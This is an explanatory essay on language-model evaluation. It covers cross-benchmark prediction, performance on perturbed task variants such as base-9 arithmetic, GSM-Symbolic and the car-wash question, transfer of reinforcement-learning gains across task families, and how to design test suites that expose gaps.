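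Scores on one task family predict the ranking on another well when the models differ widely. If scores follow a bell curve, a correlation of 0.96 means that two models picked at random will be in the same order on both benchmarks about 91% of the time. At 0.26, the correlation for close rivals in the example above, the figure is about 59%, which is close to chance. Zhu recommends comparing models released at about the same time, because a leaderboard that mixes old and new models mostly ranks them by age. A buyer should therefore trust a ranking from another task family when the gap between models is large, and test the models on the actual task when it is small.

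A low correlation between two benchmarks need not mean a large error when one is used to estimate scores on the other. In the example with widely different models, guessing the average for every model would give a typical error of 25.5 points, and using the other benchmark would reduce it to about 7. Among the close rivals, guessing the average gives a typical error of about 5.8 points, and using the other benchmark reduces it only to 5.6. The estimates for close rivals are slightly more accurate, but it would be a mistake to use them to choose between those models, because nearly all of that accuracy comes from knowing the group's average.

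The error also depends on the task. Kearns hid one kind of puzzle at a time and predicted the best fifth of its scores after learning from the rest. Predictions based on the other puzzles had an average squared error of 1.16 on his converted scale, compared with 3.56 for predictions based on model size alone. But the error was 0.08 for questions about a table of penguins and about 70 times as large, 5.88, for puzzles about the order of events. An average error over many benchmarks is a poor guide to the error on a new one, so an evaluator needs at least a few models' results on the new task to know how far to trust the estimates.

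High scores elsewhere can't rule out a specific weakness. In a sample of 40 models from the widely spread group, lowering one average model's score on one benchmark by 30 points reduces the correlation between the two benchmarks only from 0.96 to about 0.95. Two benchmarks can therefore be almost perfectly correlated even when one model fails severely on one of them. The formula's specific deviations are, by definition, the part of a score that other benchmarks can't predict. If a particular failure would be serious, such as an agent skipping a bank's identity checks, the evaluator has to test for it in the model that will do the job.

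## Whether models that solve a task also solve its close variants

A model with a high benchmark score may do worse on slightly altered versions of the same questions. Researchers test for this with paired variants, which are copies of the original items with only one feature changed. A model that solves the originals by a general method should solve the variants about as often.

If a model does worse on a variant than on the familiar version of a task, it may have relied on something specific to the familiar version, such as a memorised answer or a cue that usually predicts the correct one. But the variant may also be harder, in which case people would do worse on it too, or the change may have made the question unclear.

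### Changed rules

Wu, Qiu and colleagues (2023), in *Reasoning or Reciting?*, changed the rules of 11 tasks and tested four models, of which GPT-4 was the strongest. The simplest task was adding two-digit numbers in an unfamiliar base. Addition in base 9 follows the same procedure as in base 10, except that each column carries at nine instead of ten, and there is no digit 9. For 45 + 38, the right-hand column adds to thirteen, which is one nine with four left over, so the column gives 4 and carries 1. The left-hand column is 4 + 3 + 1 = 8, so the answer is 84, compared with 83 in base 10.

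When told to think step by step, GPT-4 got 98.2% of the sums right in base 10 and 38.6% in base 9. To check that it had understood the instruction, the researchers also asked it which number comes next after a given one in base 9, and it was right 90% of the time. They wrote a simple check like this for each task. These are GPT-4's results on five of them:

| Task | Changed rule | Usual rule | Changed rule | Check |
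|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-digit addition | Base 9 | 98.2% | 38.6% | 90.0% |
| Working out what a program does | Lists start at position 1, not 0 | 73.5% | 24.8% | 90.9% |
| Judging whether a chess opening is legal | Knights and bishops swap places | 87.8% | 53.6% | 100% |
| Completing a trio in the card game SET | One matching rule is reversed | 100% | 61.0% | 96.0% |
| Logical deduction | Premises contradict common sense | 98.8% | 82.7% | 97.4% |

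Half of the chess openings were legal, so with the pieces swapped GPT-4 did little better than guessing, although it knew where they stood.

Wu and colleagues acknowledge that some of the changed tasks may be harder, but familiarity explains GPT-4's addition scores better than difficulty does. Sums in base 9 have slightly more digits on average than sums in base 10, and sums in base 8 have more still. Yet when GPT-4 answered without working step by step, it scored 82.3% in base 8 and only 23.4% in base 9. It also did better in base 16 (63.0%) than in base 11 (38.4%). Bases 8 and 16 are more common in training text because programmers use them. *Embers of Autoregression* found a similar pattern with common and rare ciphers.

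With 16 worked examples in the prompt, GPT-4's score in base 9 rose from 38.6% to 88.4%, so the drop doesn't mean that it couldn't add in that base. It also hadn't simply memorised its base-10 answers, since it got 83.4% of four-digit sums right in base 10 and there are 81 million pairs of four-digit numbers. More likely, it had a procedure for addition that worked most reliably in the base it had practised. Wu and colleagues say that reasoning and reciting can coexist, partly because models that did better under the usual rules mostly did better under the changed ones too.

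The researchers didn't test people, so we have no human score to compare with 38.6%. They expect that people would also make mistakes under time pressure but could handle the new rules if they had long enough, which is plausible. The models are from early 2023, before reasoning training. That training later removed most of the difference in performance between common and rare versions of the *Embers* tasks, so we shouldn't assume that current models still struggle with base 9.

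### New names and numbers

Changing the names and numbers in a word problem does not change the rules needed to solve it. In *GSM-Symbolic*, Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024) turned 100 problems from GSM8K, a popular benchmark of school arithmetic, into templates. They filled each template with 50 new sets of names and numbers and tested 25 models. They also made versions with extra conditions and versions with an irrelevant clause. The table gives the results for four of the models.

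| | Original problems | New names and numbers | Two more conditions | Irrelevant clause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-mini | 85.0% | 80.7% | 37.5% | 18.0% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 92.0% | 88.3% | 63.4% | 30.0% |
| GPT-4o | 95.0% | 94.9% | 88.0% | 63.1% |
| o1-preview | 96.0% | 92.7% | 94.0% | 77.4% |

Changing the numbers in a problem lowered performance more than changing the names. The researchers, most of them at Apple, suspected that some of the original problems had leaked into training data, and they hypothesized that models copy reasoning steps from their training instead of reasoning logically. They argued, without testing any schoolchildren, that a child who understood the mathematics wouldn't vary like this.

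The drops in the second column are small, and each model answered only 100 original problems, so three lucky answers would account for nearly all of o1-preview's drop. Desi Ivanova and two colleagues raised this objection in *Towards more rigorous evaluations of language models* (ICLR Blogposts, 2025). Mirzadeh and colleagues disagree about the right statistical test, but they concede in an appendix that the results are not significant under their critics' assumptions.

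*The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest* (Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez, 2026) then retested 20 of the open models, allowing for some templates being harder than others, and found a significant change in only eight. It also found that the new problems contained larger numbers than the originals, contrary to the Apple team's claim. It measured this by adding up the base-10 logarithms of the whole numbers in each problem, a sum that rises by about one for each extra digit. A problem about 8 boxes of 12 pens scores about 2, and one about 80 boxes of 120 pens scores about 4. Adjusting for this measure removed the effect in half of the remaining cases.

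For five of the eight models, the effect also disappeared when Długosz and colleagues reworded the prompt or asked for a short program instead of a written solution. All eight models were small, with at most about 9 billion parameters. New names and numbers therefore seem to have hurt a few weak models, some of which had trouble with arithmetic or with keeping track of quantities. The experiment gives little reason to think that these changes hurt strong models.

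The extra conditions, by contrast, make the problems harder. In one example, the price of a phone call falls after 10 minutes. The harder version adds a second price cut after 25 minutes and a 25% discount if the bill is over $10. Mirzadeh and colleagues point out that accuracy fell faster with each added condition. Gemma 2 27B, for example, fell from 88.3% to 80.7% with one more condition and to 63.4% with two. But a discount that depends on the total takes several steps to apply, so a model with a steady error rate per step could show the same pattern. o1-preview's accuracy did not drop even with both conditions added.

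### An irrelevant clause

Accuracy dropped most when problems included a clause that doesn't affect the answer. In one problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, but five of Sunday's are smaller than average. The total is 44 + 58 + 88 = 190. OpenAI's o1-mini subtracted the five small kiwis and answered 185. On problems of this kind, GPT-4o's accuracy fell by about 32 points and o1-preview's by about 15. Worked examples in the prompt, including eight versions of the same problem without the clause, didn't help most models.

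*Revisiting GSM-Symbolic* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, defends the models by arguing that someone would mention that five kiwis were small only if they wanted them left out. The post repeats the Apple team's experiment with GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Haiku 4.5. Because the Apple team had not released its problems with irrelevant clauses, the post uses 945 new ones written by Opus, with GPT-5.5 judging whether each clause was truly irrelevant. On the full set, the post reports drops in accuracy much like the original ones. On the 117 problems whose clauses GPT-5.5 judged truly irrelevant, each model's drop was between 0 and 2 points and statistically indistinguishable from zero.

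GPT-4o was in both experiments, and its drop disappeared too, so the improvement came from choosing different clauses and not from newer models. But the filter may have been too strict. It removed as ambiguous a clause about the same bags holding 8 kilos last season. A careful reader would ignore last season's weight, and would also have avoided o1-preview's mistake on a problem in the original study. That problem included today's prices, a question about what a customer should pay now, and a note that prices had been 10% lower last year. o1-preview calculated the bill at last year's prices.

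Other strong models will probably ignore a clause that GPT-5.5 easily recognises as irrelevant, so the filter could have removed misleading clauses along with ambiguous ones. When Opus judged the clauses instead, it approved 36% rather than 12%, and there was still no detectable drop, but that is a weak check on Opus itself. Human answers to the same problems would show which clauses are ambiguous, but neither study collected any. For now, the rerun is good evidence that the original drops overstate the problem, but weaker evidence that current models can't be misled by a plausible detail.

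### Small edits that change the method

The original method still works after all of these edits. *MATH-Perturb* (Huang, Guo and colleagues, 2025) compares them with edits that look just as small but make the original method fail. Twelve doctoral students wrote one variant of each kind for 279 of the hardest problems in MATH, a benchmark drawn from American school competitions.

In one original problem, ten people sit at a round table, three are chosen at random, and the task is to find the probability that they are in consecutive seats. There are 120 ways to choose three people and 10 ways for them to be consecutive, so the answer is 1/12. In the hard variant, the three give presentations in a random order, and the task is to find the probability that the first presenter sits next to the second and the second next to the third. This requires the three to be consecutive with the second presenter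 in the middle, which happens in a third of the orders, so the answer is 1/36. Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved the variant in half of its 20 attempts. About 30% of its errors came from treating the new condition as the old one and answering 1/12.

| | Original | Same method works | New method needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1-mini | 94.3% | 95.0% | 78.5% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 92.5% | 91.0% | 78.1% |
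| GPT-4o | 67.0% | 62.0% | 39.4% |
| MetaMath 13B | 21.2% | 7.5% | 5.7% |

The middle column shows that the strongest of the 18 models lost little or no accuracy when the numbers in a problem changed. MetaMath, a small model specialised in mathematics, had the pattern of scores that memorisation produces. After a trivial edit, its score fell from 32.3% to 7.3% on problems from the MATH training set but rose from 5.2% to 7.8% on problems from the test set.

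The drop in the last column is harder to interpret, because the students wrote these variants to need more advanced skills. We would expect any solver, including a person, to do somewhat worse on them. To find out how much of the drop came from reusing the original problem's method, Huang and colleagues read 20 of o1-mini's wrong solutions and attributed about 40% of them to memorisation. With only 20 solutions, the true share could be anywhere from about 20% to 65%. If 40% is right, most of o1-mini's errors were ordinary failures on a harder problem.

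### Final answers and proofs

A tester can also keep the subject but ask for a different kind of answer, such as a proof instead of a number. Many competitions, such as the AIME in the United States, ask only for a number, which a model can get right without a valid argument. For example, if you join every pair of points on a circle with a straight line, the lines divide the circle into 1, 2, 4 and 8 regions for one to four points. Anyone who spots the doubling will correctly predict 16 regions for five points. But any proof that the number always doubles must contain an error, because six points give at most 31 regions.

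In March 2025, reasoning models were doing very well on the AIME, which grades only final answers. *Proof or Bluff?* (Petrov, Dekoninck et al., 2025) tested 11 of the best models on that year's USA Mathematical Olympiad, which requires detailed proofs, and found that they had great difficulty producing rigorous ones. Training on checkable answers could produce this gap, since an automatic checker would give full marks to a correct answer even if the model had guessed it.

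However, the Olympiad's problems require proofs and are also harder than the AIME's, so some of the models would probably have done worse on them even if they had only needed to give a number. A cleaner test would mark both the final answer and the argument on the same set of problems.

The weakness didn't last long in the leading systems. That same summer, Google's and OpenAI's systems succeeded at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which also requires proofs. Because the systems and the contest were different, we can't say exactly how much proof writing improved in those few months. But the result shows that training largely on checkable answers doesn't permanently prevent language models from writing proofs.

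### The car-wash question

The irrelevant clauses in school problems are artificial, but everyday questions contain misleading details too. In February 2026, a question almost identical to Anuradha Weeraman's, but with a car wash in place of the repair shop, spread on social media. All four chatbots in the original post recommended walking. *The Model Says Walk* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports that the company Opper AI then tried the question on 53 models, and only five answered correctly every time.

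*Would You Walk to the Car Wash?* (2026) calls this salience bias. The distance is given in the question and suggests walking, while the need to bring the car is unstated. On this account, the models know that a car wash needs a car but don't use that knowledge.

*Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality* (2026) asked a model whether someone should drive to a car wash, and had it fill in a template describing the situation and then the task before it answered. In one set of 20 trials, the model recommended driving in the 17 where it had described the task as getting the car to the car wash, but not in the three where it had described the task as getting the person there. The template added no information about cars, so the model must already have had the information it needed.

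The follow-up, *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning* (2026), found that Claude Sonnet 4.6 answered correctly in all 100 trials with the template alone, and explained every time that the car had to be there. When the template was part of a longer prompt like those companies use in their products, Sonnet was right in 0 of 20 trials with one prompt and 6 of 20 with another. A tester who used only the longer prompts might have concluded that Sonnet couldn't solve the problem.

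### Distance and the need for a car

Li and colleagues wanted to know how models weigh the distance against the need for a car. They used seven open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, because these allow researchers to read off the exact probability of each answer. For distances d from 10 metres to 100 kilometres, they calculated

s(d) = log P(walk) − log P(drive)

which is positive when the model favours walking. They did this for the car wash and for a coffee shop, where walking makes sense if the distance is short. A model that treated the car as essential would have a negative score for the car wash at every distance, however short. Instead, the two curves had nearly the same shape in all seven models:

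s(d) for the car wash ≈ s(d) for coffee + δ

Here δ is a roughly constant, negative shift. The need for a car made the models more likely to choose driving, but by about the same amount at every distance, as if it were one consideration among others. Six of the models favoured walking to the car wash at short range and switched to driving only at a distance between 200 metres and 3 kilometres.

The seventh model, GPT-OSS-120B, favoured driving to the car wash at every distance, but its curve fell in the same way. Even for coffee 10 metres away, its score was only 0.9, or about a 71% chance of walking rather than driving. Its shift of −2.5 lowers the car wash score to about −1.6, or a 17% chance of walking. It got the question right largely because its preference for walking was already weak.

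To measure the probabilities, the researchers made each model answer immediately after the question, without reasoning first. The results therefore don't show whether a model would have accounted for the car after a few sentences of reasoning.

### Removing the reason to drive

A model's score on car-wash questions alone may be misleading if the model can answer "drive" for the wrong reason. Li and colleagues therefore wrote 100 pairs of everyday scenarios in which only one version has an unstated constraint. For instance, a person going to the car wash to buy a gift card doesn't need the car. In another pair, a couch is changed to a lamp, so the item is no longer hard to carry. The models could reason as they normally do before choosing between two options.

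Let p₁ be the share of trials in which a model chooses the cautious option (such as driving) when the constraint applies, and p₂ the share when it doesn't. The researchers define

selectivity = p₁ − p₂

A model that always chooses to drive would get every car-wash question right, but its selectivity would be 1 − 1 = 0. These are the results for four of the ten models and for people:

| | Constraint applies (p₁) | Constraint removed (p₂) | Selectivity |
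|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 99% | 12% | 0.88 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100% | 18% | 0.82 |
| GPT-5.4 | 92% | 31% | 0.61 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 80% | 39% | 0.41 |
| People | 96.5% | 9.8% | 0.87 |

Claude Opus 4.6 had a perfect score when the constraint applied but ranked only fourth on selectivity, because it often chose the cautious option when there was no reason to. All ten models made this mistake more often than the opposite one. Nine of them were less selective than people, although the human scores are somewhat inflated because Li and colleagues used the same people's ratings to choose the scenarios.

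Ambiguity may explain some answers to the question that went viral. Someone who asks whether to walk or drive normally has a choice, and might be going to the car wash only to book an appointment. But ambiguity is a poor explanation for failures on the researchers' scenarios, because raters largely agreed on the answers. The raters could answer that both options were fine or that it depended, and the researchers kept a scenario only if at least four of the five raters for each version agreed on one option. This removed 41 of the original 141 scenarios.

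Results on the pairs also cast doubt on whether prompting fixes the problem. Li and colleagues gave four models three general prompts, one of which asked for a list of the conditions needed to reach the goal. Only one of the 12 combinations reliably increased selectivity, and by just 0.04. The template's earlier successes came from the car-wash question alone, without a version in which walking was right, so we don't know whether the template makes models more selective or mainly makes them more likely to recommend driving.

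Most of the remaining errors in the car-wash direction involve an object that has to be at the destination. Across the ten models, the cautious option was chosen in 73% of trials on those scenarios and in at least 92% on every other kind. GPT-5.4 chose it only 47% of the time. When asked whether to walk or drive across the street to have new tyres put on a car, the models on average chose driving in 46% of trials.

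## Whether training on one task family carries over to others

Researchers have to change how models are trained to find out whether practice at one task family helps with another, because correlations across finished models can't show this. If the general-capability view is right, practice at mathematics should also raise scores in coding, logic and reading, but if the separate-training view is right, it should raise mathematics scores and little else.

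### What a fair test needs

A fair test starts every run from the same model, because different models already vary in too many ways. Each run trains a copy on one task family, with equal effort across runs. The tester then scores every copy on every family, using problems kept out of the training data, and puts the results in a table with training families as rows and test families as columns. Gains on the family a copy was trained on show that the training worked, and gains on other families show transfer.

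Equal training effort is hard to define across task families, because the same settings can work better for one family than another. *GlyphBench* (2026), which studies whether playing games improves a model's reasoning, compares game practice with training on 100 mathematics problems and on 100 coding problems, using the same training settings for both problem sets. The copy of the model trained on mathematics improved quickly and then levelled off, while the copy trained on coding learned more slowly and erratically. If the coding copy then did poorly in other task families, the reason might be that it had learned less to carry over.

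### Six kinds of reasoning problem

Cheng, Hao and colleagues came close to this design in *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective* (2025). They used two sizes of Qwen2.5, Alibaba's open-weight model, and trained each copy by reinforcement learning on 3,000 problems from one of six domains: mathematics, code, science, logic puzzles, questions about tables, and simulation, which mostly means working out what a program does without running it. They trained another copy on all 18,000 problems.

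Mathematics, code and science scores improved even when the training came from other domains, but scores on logic, simulation and tables rose mainly after training on those domains. The researchers attribute this to Qwen's pretraining, which included far more mathematics, code and science, so that almost any reinforcement learning could bring that knowledge out. Training on other domains clearly raised scores on easier mathematics and coding benchmarks, but helped much less on harder ones such as the AIME.

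For each copy, the researchers kept the saved version with the best average score across the test tasks. This favours versions that do well outside their own domain, so it may overstate transfer. The copy trained on all six domains did about as well as the specialist in each one, or better, so practice in the other five domains did little harm.

Training on harder problems made transfer worse in some cases. When the smaller model trained on difficult mathematics instead of the full range, its AIME score rose from 15.8% to 21.7%, but its score on HumanEval, a test of writing short programs, fell from 82.3% to 73.1%.

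In a larger experiment, a model trained on all six domains scored 39.4% on zebra puzzles, in which the solver uses clues to match people with houses, pets and so on. Three models that other teams had trained from the same starting point, mostly on mathematics and science, scored 1% or less. Scores this low suggest that many answers were missing or in the wrong format, because the scoring gives credit for partly correct answers and even guesses should earn some. The low scores therefore may not show a complete failure to transfer.

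*When Domains Interact* (2026) found the same asymmetry in a newer, smaller Qwen model. Mathematics improved after training in any of four domains, science improved somewhat less readily, and logic and puzzles each improved mainly after training on problems of the same kind.

### From mathematics to other abilities

Huan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, trained Qwen3-14B-Base on mathematics alone, in two ways. One copy learned by supervised fine-tuning, which means imitating worked solutions, in this case from a larger Qwen model. The other learned by reinforcement learning, with a reward for correct final answers. These are some of the results, in per cent:

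| Benchmark | Before | Imitation | Reinforcement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics (average of four) | 27.7 | 49.8 | 53.8 |
| GPQA (science) | 42.6 | 55.9 | 57.7 |
| LiveCodeBench (coding) | 29.7 | 21.9 | 40.6 |
| ACPBench (planning) | 10.7 | 68.6 | 65.4 |
| HeadQA (medicine) | 37.6 | 34.8 | 40.2 |
| IFEval (following instructions) | 69.2 | 42.3 | 70.0 |

Reinforcement learning and imitation both greatly improved the model's mathematics, but imitation made it worse at coding and following instructions. Transfer therefore depends on the training method as well as the task families. Huan and colleagues also audited more than 20 released models and again found better transfer after reinforcement learning. They found that reinforcement learning changed a model's internal patterns and word choice less than imitation did, which may be why it preserved other abilities.

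They summarise transfer with an index:

transfer index = average relative gain elsewhere / average relative gain in mathematics

A relative gain is the improvement divided by the starting score, so a benchmark with a very low starting score can dominate the index. After reinforcement learning, the relative gain was 511% on ACPBench and 7 to 37% on the other three non-mathematical reasoning benchmarks. The published scores give an index of about 84% for these four benchmarks (the paper reports 79.6%), but about 15% without ACPBench. Both training methods produced a similar jump on ACPBench, so the original model may mostly have been answering in the wrong format.

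Even without ACPBench, training on mathematics added 15 points in science and 11 in coding. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (Cheng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether this happens in other models by training Qwen3-14B-Base and Google's Gemma 3 12B on the same 48,000 mathematics problems. Both got better at mathematics, but on many other tasks their scores moved in opposite directions. Gemma had already been trained to follow instructions, while this version of Qwen had only been pretrained, so some of Qwen's gains outside mathematics may have come from learning how to answer questions at all.

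The researchers explain the difference with a simplified model that first selects a strategy and then carries it out. Reinforcement learning makes strategies that work on the training problems more likely to be selected. Suppose a model would use strategy A on a new task 50% of the time, B 30% and C 20%, and that mathematical training eliminates C but keeps the ratio of A to B the same. The model now uses A 0.5 / 0.8 = 62.5% of the time. Its success rate on the new task rises from 50% to 62.5% if only A solves it, but falls from 20% to zero if only C does. On this account, whether mathematics helps with coding depends partly on which strategies the model tended to use before training.

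### Transfer between puzzles

Stojanovski, Stanley and colleagues (2025), in *REASONING GYM*, built more than 100 programs that generate puzzles and check the answers, so a model can train on an unlimited supply of new problems. They trained each copy of a small Qwen model (3 billion parameters) on one category of puzzle and tested it on others. The table gives the change in score, in points, for each training category. A dash marks a combination they did not report.

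| Tested on | Score before | Algebra | Algorithms | Logic | Games |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Algebra | 23.8% | – | +29.1 | – | +21.8 |
| Algorithms | 13.5% | +7.2 | – | +2.9 | – |
| Arithmetic | 29.6% | +16.6 | +15.6 | – | – |
| Geometry | 0.8% | – | +22.3 | – | +6.0 |
| Graphs | 19.8% | – | – | +9.1 | +2.7 |
| Cognition | 11.6% | – | – | +13.3 | +13.1 |
| Games | 8.4% | +0.8 | – | −0.8 | – |
| ARC | 6.5% | −2.3 | – | – | −2.2 |

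Scores rose in 13 of the 16 combinations, including some that paired tasks with little obvious in common, such as games and algebra. Scores on games hardly changed, and scores on ARC's visual puzzles fell slightly.

These results favour the general-capability view, but part of the gain may be better formatting. Training rewarded both correct answers and the required layout, and the researchers attribute some of the early rise in reward to layout. The geometry score started at 0.8%, so it could have risen considerably through better formatting. The gains also depended on the model. After training on the mathematical puzzles, Qwen gained 9.7 points on the standard MATH benchmark, while a Llama model of similar size gained only 1.1 points despite more training steps.

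### Larger models and longer jobs

In *Cross-Benchmark Transfer from RL on Agentic Coding Tasks*, Mehta, Ritchie and Chen (2026) trained Kimi K2.7 Code, an open-weight model with a trillion parameters, hundreds of times as many as most of these models have. The researchers work for Surge AI, which supplies training data, and used 1,700 of its tasks, some in code repositories and some on the command line. The model improved on all six outside benchmarks, including SWE-Bench Pro (from 60.1% to 64.8%) and Terminal-Bench 2.1 (from 67.4% to 82.0%). It also improved in two harnesses that the training had not used.

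The untrained model's failures on DeepSWE, one of the benchmarks, were often near misses. The median failed attempt passed 86% of the tests for the requested feature. Mehta and colleagues conclude that the model mainly learned to finish work properly by covering every requirement, testing its code and not breaking what already worked. Those habits should be useful outside coding. But all six benchmarks involve similar work on computers, the trained model took each only once, and Surge AI has a commercial interest in showing that its data helps.

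They also cite an earlier result from their own group in which training carried over between less similar tasks. Training on office work, with no software engineering tasks, raised a model's SWE-Bench Pro score from 20.5% to 26.3%. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025), a technical report from the developer DeepSeek, found that reinforcement learning on code and web search alone did not improve results on three benchmarks of tool use, including the customer-service benchmark τ²-Bench. Reinforcement learning on a wide range of invented agent tasks improved those results substantially.

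Transfer between checkable and open-ended tasks also seems asymmetric. *Where and What to Reward?* (2026) trained small models on chat requests, using a reward model (a program that estimates how good an answer is) in place of an answer checker. The models' gains in mathematics and code nearly matched those from mathematical training. Training with a checker brought only limited gains on open-ended tasks, whatever the prompts. These limited gains fit the separate-training view, which predicts that training on mathematics will do little for essays. But the large gain in mathematics from chat training doesn't fit that view, unless the training merely drew out mathematical ability the models already had.

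### Drawing out what the model could already do

Training can improve a score without adding any ability, most clearly when the model learns the required answer format. *Counterexample Generation via Per-Theorem Symbolic Verifiers* (2026) trained a model to find counterexamples to false mathematical claims, then tested it on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems. The model's score rose from 13% to 55% after imitation and to 65% after reinforcement learning. Much of the first gain came from formatting, because the original model had largely ignored the required answer template, so the 10-point gain from reinforcement learning is better evidence of transfer.

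In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) showed that the problem goes beyond format. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on mathematics problems but gave out rewards at random, regardless of whether its answers were right. Its MATH-500 score rose by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points when correct answers were rewarded. By this comparison, only about 8 of the 29 points depended on accurate rewards. Llama and OLMo models gained little from random rewards or got worse.

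Part of the explanation is a habit that Qwen had picked up in pretraining. It wrote Python code as a way of reasoning in 65% of its answers, although it couldn't run the code. Those answers were right 60.9% of the time and the others 28.0%, which gives the overall starting score:

0.65 × 60.9% + 0.35 × 28.0% = 49.4%

After training, Qwen used code in more than 90% of its answers. If its answers with code had stayed as accurate as before, using code every time would have raised the score only to 60.9%, a gain of 11.5 points. More frequent use of code can therefore explain at most about half of the gain from random rewards, unless it also made the answers more accurate.

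A later version of *Spurious Rewards* explains how random rewards could strengthen a habit. The training method limits how much each update can change the model, and this limit also makes already common behaviour more common. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) offers a different explanation, that Qwen2.5 had probably seen many of the test problems in pretraining. The 2025 AIME was written after the models' training data ended, and Shao and colleagues' results on it are consistent with this explanation. Random and other flawed rewards changed Qwen's score by between −0.4 and +4.5 points, and correct rewards did clearly better. But the 2025 problems are also harder, which could explain the smaller gains.

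Researchers can look for hidden ability by giving the original model many attempts at each problem. If it solves a problem with probability p on each attempt, then

chance of at least one success in N attempts = 1 − (1 − p)ᴺ

In Cheng, Hao and colleagues' study, the smaller original model caught up with its trained version on the AIME when both had 64 attempts at each problem. This suggests that training had mostly made the model more likely to produce solutions it could already find. On zebra puzzles, the trained models solved more than the originals even when given many attempts, which suggests that training had taught them something new.

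Cheng, Huang and colleagues found that training Qwen on mathematics raised its success on an unrelated puzzle, BoxNet, from 34% to 51% with 1,024 attempts. This isn't conclusive evidence that Qwen gained a new ability. If training raised the chance of solving a problem in one attempt from 0.01% to 0.1%, the chance of solving it within 1,024 attempts would rise from 10% to 64%, even though the model could already solve it occasionally. Cheng, Huang and colleagues also compared each of 3,840 answers from the trained model with 16 attempts by the original model at the same question. They found that 12.7% of the answers used a method that didn't appear in those 16 attempts. But a method that the original model used 5% of the time would be missing from 16 attempts 44% of the time, so some of these methods were probably not new.

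### Preparing every model for the test

If only some models have been trained on problems like a benchmark's, testers can give every model the same training before testing. Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2026) did this with 61 open-weight models and 24 benchmarks in *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*. They fine-tuned 1,464 copies, one for each pairing of model and benchmark, on the benchmark's training problems and then tested each copy on that benchmark.

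Average agreement between the benchmarks' rankings, measured by Kendall's τ, rose from 0.52 to 0.76 after the extra training. Kendall's τ is the share of model pairs that two benchmarks rank in the same order minus the share they rank in opposite orders. Ignoring ties, two benchmarks therefore agreed on average on 76% of model pairs before the extra training and 88% after it. Agreement improved for 274 of the 276 pairs of benchmarks.

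The score matrix also became simpler. Its first principal component explained 70% of the variance before the extra training and 86% after it (93% among Qwen models alone). Zhang and colleagues describe the new matrix as essentially rank one, whereas Zeng and Papailiopoulos needed a second pattern to get the best predictions for the published scores they studied.

Proponents of the general-capability view can say that unequal preparation had been hiding a single underlying ability. Another result supports this view. Among models that had only been pretrained, those that predicted ordinary text better before the extra training also tended to do better on the benchmarks after it, with an average τ of 0.78.

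Proponents of the separate-training view can reply that, as they had said, the original scores were uneven because developers had trained their models for different tasks. The extra training also always came from the same benchmark as the test, so the experiment didn't test whether practice for one benchmark helps on another. The models may share a capacity to learn from practice, but each would still need practice at every task. The models also ranged from 70 million to 14 billion parameters, and that range by itself raises the agreement between rankings.

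In *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks*, Wang and Heckel (2026) gave models practice that added almost no new information. Each model practised first on one problem with a known answer, then on the benchmark's own questions, with its most common answer to each treated as correct. Versions of Qwen2.5-Math-7B with extra reasoning training had led the original by 27 points on average, but the lead almost vanished after all the models had practised this way.

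One exception was DeepSeek-R1-Distill, which was trained on a stronger model's solutions and kept its advantage. So some training does seem to add ability, even if much of it only prepares a model for the test. The main experiment used Qwen models, the same family that had improved when trained with random rewards, but Wang and Heckel saw a similar pattern with Llama models.

### Which families benefit

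There is fairly good evidence that training Qwen models on almost any reasoning task improves their performance in mathematics, simple coding and science. Much of that benefit probably comes from drawing out what the models had already learned in pretraining. Training on other tasks helps much less with logic puzzles, ARC's visual puzzles, simulation and tables. Training on some software tasks carries over to others, even in a very large model, but DeepSeek's result is a reason not to assume that it also carries over to customer service.

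A combination of the two views fits this asymmetry better than either does alone. In the combined view, pretraining builds many abilities at once, and later training either brings them out or, where pretraining covered little of the task, has to teach it directly. If abilities were wholly separate, training on algorithm puzzles shouldn't help with algebra, and if one ability governed everything, training on mathematics should help with logic about as much as training on logic helps with mathematics.

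Outsiders can't test whether this holds for the leading commercial models, because they would need a copy from before the relevant training, which companies rarely release. Zhang and colleagues point out that some providers don't easily allow customers to fine-tune their models. Customers who can fine-tune a model start with a finished product whose training data are secret. If fine-tuning it on coding leaves its mathematics score unchanged, coding may not help with mathematics, or the developer may already have trained the model so heavily in mathematics that there was little left to gain. If the score rises, the fine-tuning may only have drawn out skills from that earlier training.

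Researchers can retrain a model with open weights but may still not know what data it was originally trained on. OLMo's developers also publish its training data, so researchers can check whether a supposedly new task family was in it. For commercial models, only the developers can check this.

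## How to design a suite that exposes gaps

Outside evaluators rarely know which tasks a model was trained on, so they can't predict where it will be weak and have to find its gaps by testing. Their suite needs task families that include the weak spots, and enough items in each family to distinguish a real gap from an unlucky sample.

### Choosing the task families

A builder can choose task families from a list of abilities, such as memory and reasoning, from a list of practical skills, such as serving a bank's customers, or from records of what people ask models to do. Records are the most realistic, and researchers can get them from public collections of chatbot conversations such as WildChat. But people tend to stop asking a model for things it does badly, so its weaknesses may be rare in the records. An employer can learn from tests of practical skills how well a model does a job, but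 not why it fails. An agent that mishandles a bank customer may have forgotten the request, misunderstood the bank's rules or planned its steps badly.

Ability tests can separate these causes, but a model that passes each of them may still fail to combine the abilities in real work. In the Google DeepMind paper *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026), Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues therefore treat ability tests and workflow tests as complementary. They recommend ability tests for explaining failures, and they insist that anyone deploying a system for a specific purpose also test it on the important workflows.

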